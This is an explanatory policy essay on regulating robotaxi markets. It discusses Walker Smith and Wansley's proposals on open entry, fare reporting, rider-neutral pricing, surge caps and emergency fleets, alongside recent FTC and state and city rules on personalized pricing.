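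American cities have regulated taxis by fixing fares, limiting the number of taxis and requiring them to serve everyone. But companies could not compete by charging less, so they had little reason to cut costs. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) try to protect riders while avoiding that problem. They expect a few companies to dominate robotaxi markets, because driving software costs billions to develop and cars on busier networks drive less distance empty. Their plan first encourages competition, then adds protections in case one company dominates anyway.

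### Making room for competitors

Under open entry, any company that meets the safety rules could enter a city and run as many cars as it liked. This is roughly how California already works, with its motor vehicle department checking safety and its utilities commission otherwise leaving entry open. Open entry weakens both market power and coordination because high fares attract new companies, and it lets companies add cars when there is a shortage. It may also increase traffic, and an established company could flood a city with cars to keep others out. Walker Smith and Wansley prefer to manage traffic by charging for driving rather than limiting the number of cars.

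In the earlier example of two competing fleets, if the city limited each fleet to 120 cars instead of 160 to reduce traffic, the peak fare would rise from $34 to the monopoly level of $38. The limit would create the same shortage of cars that competition law forbids the companies to arrange between themselves.

The plan also covers subscriptions, which can give an established company lasting market power. Someone who has paid in advance for a month of travel has little reason to try a newcomer that serves only part of the city. Walker Smith and Wansley would let subscribers cancel at any time and get a refund for the unused part. Companies would then have less predictable income and might charge more for subscriptions. The rule would do little about Waymo's $29.99 membership, because it would refund about $20 to a member who quit after ten days but leave in place the priority matching and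 ride credits that keep people loyal.

Walker Smith and Wansley's third proposal for competition is one-stop access, which would let riders compare and book competing fleets in one place. They would make participation optional for small companies and perhaps compulsory for dominant ones. Finland already requires transport companies to give outsiders access to their schedules and prices. One-stop access would help reduce market power that comes from riders always opening the same app. But each fleet would have to keep setting its own fares, or the shared app could set fares for several rivals at once.

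### Whether public fares help rivals coordinate

Walker Smith and Wansley would also make companies report the fare for every ride to a regulator. California already collects details of each trip, such as where it starts and ends. If it also collected fares, the state could see when a company was using its market power, and a newcomer could see the fares it had to beat. They accept that open fares may make tacit collusion easier, but doubt this matters much because pricing software could coordinate without open fares.

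They are probably right about quoted fares, which a company can already sample in a rival's app. It would learn more from records of completed rides, which show how many people paid each fare in each district, including any member discounts. A pricing agent with a live feed of these records could spot a selective price cut within minutes.

German filling stations had reported their prices publicly for years, but their margins rose only after they adopted pricing software. Public prices evidently weren't enough to raise margins on their own, though they may have helped the software do so. In the simulations described earlier, seeing a rival's prices helped some kinds of agent coordinate but made little difference to others.

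A city could avoid much of the problem by collecting the records immediately and publishing them months later, as totals for each district. Riders need live quotes only for the trips they are about to take, and a newcomer can plan with older figures. Some of the problem would remain, because a rival's software can also read an app that shows riders every fleet's live fare.

### Fares that depend on the rider

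Individual pricing, also called personalized or surveillance pricing, sets fares based on the rider rather than the moment, as surge pricing does. If two people on the same corner request the same trip at the same time, surge pricing might charge both $30. Individual pricing might charge one $26 and the other $34 because the second person rarely turns down a quote.

Walker Smith and Wansley worry most about people who give up their cars. Someone with a car at home can drive when the fare is too high. Pricing software can learn who has that choice from the quotes riders decline, and charge everyone else more. People who expect this may keep their cars. The proposed remedy is rider-neutral fares, where everyone who requests the same trip under the same demand conditions pays the same amount. A regulator could check this by comparing the reported fares of similar rides.

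The rule has a drawback, as the earlier off-peak example shows. A monopolist that charged everyone $28 gave 440 rides an hour and left 80 cars idle. If it knew the most each person would pay, it could charge them that amount and fill all 300 cars, giving 600 rides an hour at an average of $35. Its profit would rise from $9,680 to $17,400 an hour. Another 160 people an hour would get a ride. But at the $28 fare, riders as a group valued their rides at $4,840 an hour more than they paid, and they would lose all of that.

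Real software can't make predictions this accurate, and some poorer riders might pay less under individual pricing. Walker Smith and Wansley concede its overall effect on welfare is hard to judge. Their case for a ban is strongest where one company controls a service people can't do without.

A company could partly evade the rule by charging more in neighborhoods where many people have given up their cars. Toft and colleagues' agents learned to charge more in richer areas without any data on riders' incomes. Walker Smith and Wansley suggest limiting how finely fares can vary by place, perhaps by letting them differ between neighborhoods but not within them.

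Rider-neutral fares would also rule out the only practical way to run a regret audit, which is to have the software draw a new random fare for each quote.

### The federal inquiry and the state laws

On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Lyft, to explain how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' pay. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that they have 45 days to respond, so the answers are due around mid-December. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. No robotaxi operator is on the list, but Uber's answers could cover the Waymo rides it sells in Austin and Atlanta. For a study it began in 2024, the FTC questioned consultants and software suppliers, and it now says it learned "nothing about actual pricing decisions" from them.

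In August the FTC proposed a policy under which a company that doesn't tell customers how it uses their data to set a price may be breaking the law. The agency also said it can't ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. For now, federal action is therefore more likely to make companies disclose how they use customer data than to lower fares.

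New York State already requires this notice: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The rule covers services as well as goods, so it should apply to a fare based on a rider's past choices, but not to a surge fare based only on the trip and current demand. *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected a challenge from retailers and that their appeal was pending in April. State lawmakers passed a much broader ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by early September.

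Most of the newer state laws concern shopping. Maryland's covers large food stores and grocery delivery. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) explains that New Jersey's law covers groceries and household goods. Connecticut bans shops and delivery services from setting individual prices, and other businesses that use individual pricing to raise online prices will usually have to post a notice. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* notes that Connecticut exempts price changes justified by supply and demand, so the law would not affect ordinary surge fares.

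Cities have gone further by banning surveillance pricing, which relies on personal data. Seattle's ban became law in October, and the New York City Council passed one by 44 votes to 5 in November (Bot Mutiny, *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban Passes Council 44-5*, 2026). The New York bill covers both goods and services (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). Uber and Lyft are among the companies that have faced scrutiny over the practice, though many of those companies deny using it (Kim, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, 2026).

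| Place | Rule on individual pricing | Status | Does it reach ride fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Notice | In force since November 2025 | Yes, if the rider's data helps set the fare |
| Maryland | Ban on higher prices for groceries | In force since October 2026 | No |
| Connecticut | Ban for shops and delivery, notice for other online sales | Starts July 2027 | Only the notice |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries and household goods | Starts August 2027 | No |
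| New York City | Ban for goods and services | Passed by the council in November 2026 | Probably |

The two state laws now in force therefore barely affect robotaxi fares. California's AB 325 deals with data about competitors, not riders.

Many of these rules also exempt discounts. Instead of charging one rider $26 and another $34, a company could advertise a $34 fare and send the first rider an $8 coupon. Several laws try to prevent this by requiring discounts to have uniform, published terms. In July, Consumer Reports (2026) urged the FTC to act against misleading discounts in ride-hailing and questioned whether anyone can offer a meaningful discount when prices change so quickly.

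### Caps on surge fares

Whether a surge cap helps riders depends on whether the cars are full. In the earlier example of a 300-car fleet, the fare that matched requests to cars at the peak was $35. If a city caps the fare at $28, the fleet will get 880 requests an hour but can serve only 600. Those who get a ride save $7, but 280 people go without, including some who needed the ride more. If people can improve their chances by waiting, the lost time may offset much of the saving. An app that sends distant cars to all these requests could even complete fewer rides than it would without the cap.

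Off-peak, the same company charged $28 with 80 cars idle. A $20 cap would put every car in use and raise rides from 440 to 600 an hour. The company would still earn $14 a ride above its running costs. But a single $28 cap for the whole day would change nothing off-peak and cause a shortage at the peak.

A cap written as a multiple of the off-peak fare can be even worse. The monopolist charges $28 off-peak and $35 at the peak, which is 1.25 times as much. A fleet that priced like the public planner would charge $20 off-peak and the same $35 at the peak, which is 1.75 times as much. A cap of 1.5 times the off-peak fare would therefore not affect the monopolist but would cause a shortage at the cheaper fleet.

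A city could instead apply a cap only when many cars are idle nearby, but the city would find it as hard to count spare cars as a regulator trying to detect coordination would. The company might also send idle cars on needless drives to avoid the cap.

Over several years, a well-chosen peak cap could also increase the number of cars. In the earlier fleet-size example, the monopolist bought 240 cars and charged $38 at the peak, because filling more cars would have meant lowering the fare for everyone. With a permanent cap of $30, it could provide up to 800 rides an hour without lowering the fare further. Each ride would cost $26 ($6 to run and $20 for the use of the car), which is less than the fare, so the company would buy the 400 cars needed for 800 rides an hour and there would be no shortage.

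At a cap of $25, however, cars bought for the peak would lose money. The city would need to know the company's costs to within a few dollars, and robotaxi costs are still very uncertain. Walker Smith and Wansley report that the equipment on a Waymo can cost as much as $100,000, while Baidu says its whole car costs less than $30,000. This uncertainty makes a cap on peak fares hard to justify now, though one might work later.

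### Limits on how often fares change

A city could slow down pricing agents by letting each company change its fares only once a day. New Jersey's grocery law has a limited rule of this kind, which allows certain cost-based price differences only if the price changes no more than once in 24 hours.

A single all-day fare would work poorly for rides. With the 300-car fleet, a $20 fare would leave 600 peak requests an hour unserved, and a $35 fare would leave half the cars idle off-peak. Companies could instead publish a different fare for each hour of the next day. Those fares could account for rush hour, but not for a sudden storm or a concert that finished early.

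Less frequent fare changes would make it much harder for some agents to learn to coordinate in the market itself. At one change a day, the Q-learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would need more than 2,300 years to settle, but the language models that Fish and colleagues tested would need only about ten months to reach high prices. Companies could also train their agents in simulators beforehand. Agents that had already learned to retaliate would still have good reason to do so, because profit tomorrow is worth almost as much as profit today.

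Requiring all companies to change fares at the same times would remove the speed advantage that Brown and MacKay describe. In the example based on their model, riders would save at most 52 cents, a small benefit given that companies would lose the ability to respond to demand.

### Larger fleets and charges for driving

The last part of Walker Smith and Wansley's plan would require the industry to keep enough cars for emergencies. Officials would decide how many cars an evacuation might need, and regulators would divide the responsibility among companies by market share. The state could pay for the extra cars. Companies have little reason to buy them on their own, partly because price-gouging laws limit what they can charge in an emergency. In California, the limit on essential goods and services is generally 10 percent above the earlier price, so a $20 fare could rise only to $22.

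The proposal is meant for emergencies, but it would also counter the market power that comes from keeping a fleet small. Suppose the monopolist with 240 cars had to own 480. It would use 440 of them at the peak without being ordered to, because it would already have paid for them, and the peak fare would fall from $38 to $28. Riders would gain $6,800 an hour and the company would lose $5,600, so the city would be better off overall in this example. If the required fleet were much larger, the cost of unused cars could easily exceed the benefit.

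More cars don't guarantee better service in an emergency. When a blackout turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in the street and some blocked intersections. A larger fleet might only have blocked more streets. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

Congestion charges would reduce traffic without limiting who can enter, but their effect on fares depends on the hour. If the city charged $3 a ride, the monopolist with 300 cars would raise its off-peak fare from $28 to $29.50. Its peak fare would stay at $35, because that fare already matches requests to cars, and the company would pay the charge out of its scarcity rent. Charging only at the peak would avoid raising off-peak fares, but the company would then buy fewer cars over time, so peak fares would eventually rise.

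### The case for waiting

Robotaxis are still a small part of the ride market, Waymo's San Francisco fares have fallen slightly, and there is no public evidence that robotaxi companies coordinate. A fare rule based on today's costs could soon be out of date, and it might keep fares up if companies treated the legal maximum as the normal price.

Early regulation could also protect Waymo from new competitors. A new company has to spend heavily on driving software, then probably subsidize rides while its network is small. Its investors will accept those losses only if they expect good profits later, and a strict fare cap would reduce those profits. Waymo has already paid most of its development costs, so the same cap is less likely to make it leave the market.

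Walker Smith and Wansley reply that rules become harder to pass once an industry has many customers and political allies, as cities learned from Uber. They would give regulators the power to set fares but keep it in reserve, hoping that the threat alone would restrain a monopolist. That threat could still worry investors, particularly if the law didn't say when regulators would use the power.

States have a much stronger reason to require fare reporting early than to cap fares early, because they can add a cap later but can't collect fares that nobody recorded. Waymo plans to begin competing directly with Uber in Austin and Atlanta in 2028. To measure how fares change when it does, Texas and Georgia would need to start collecting fare data in 2027.
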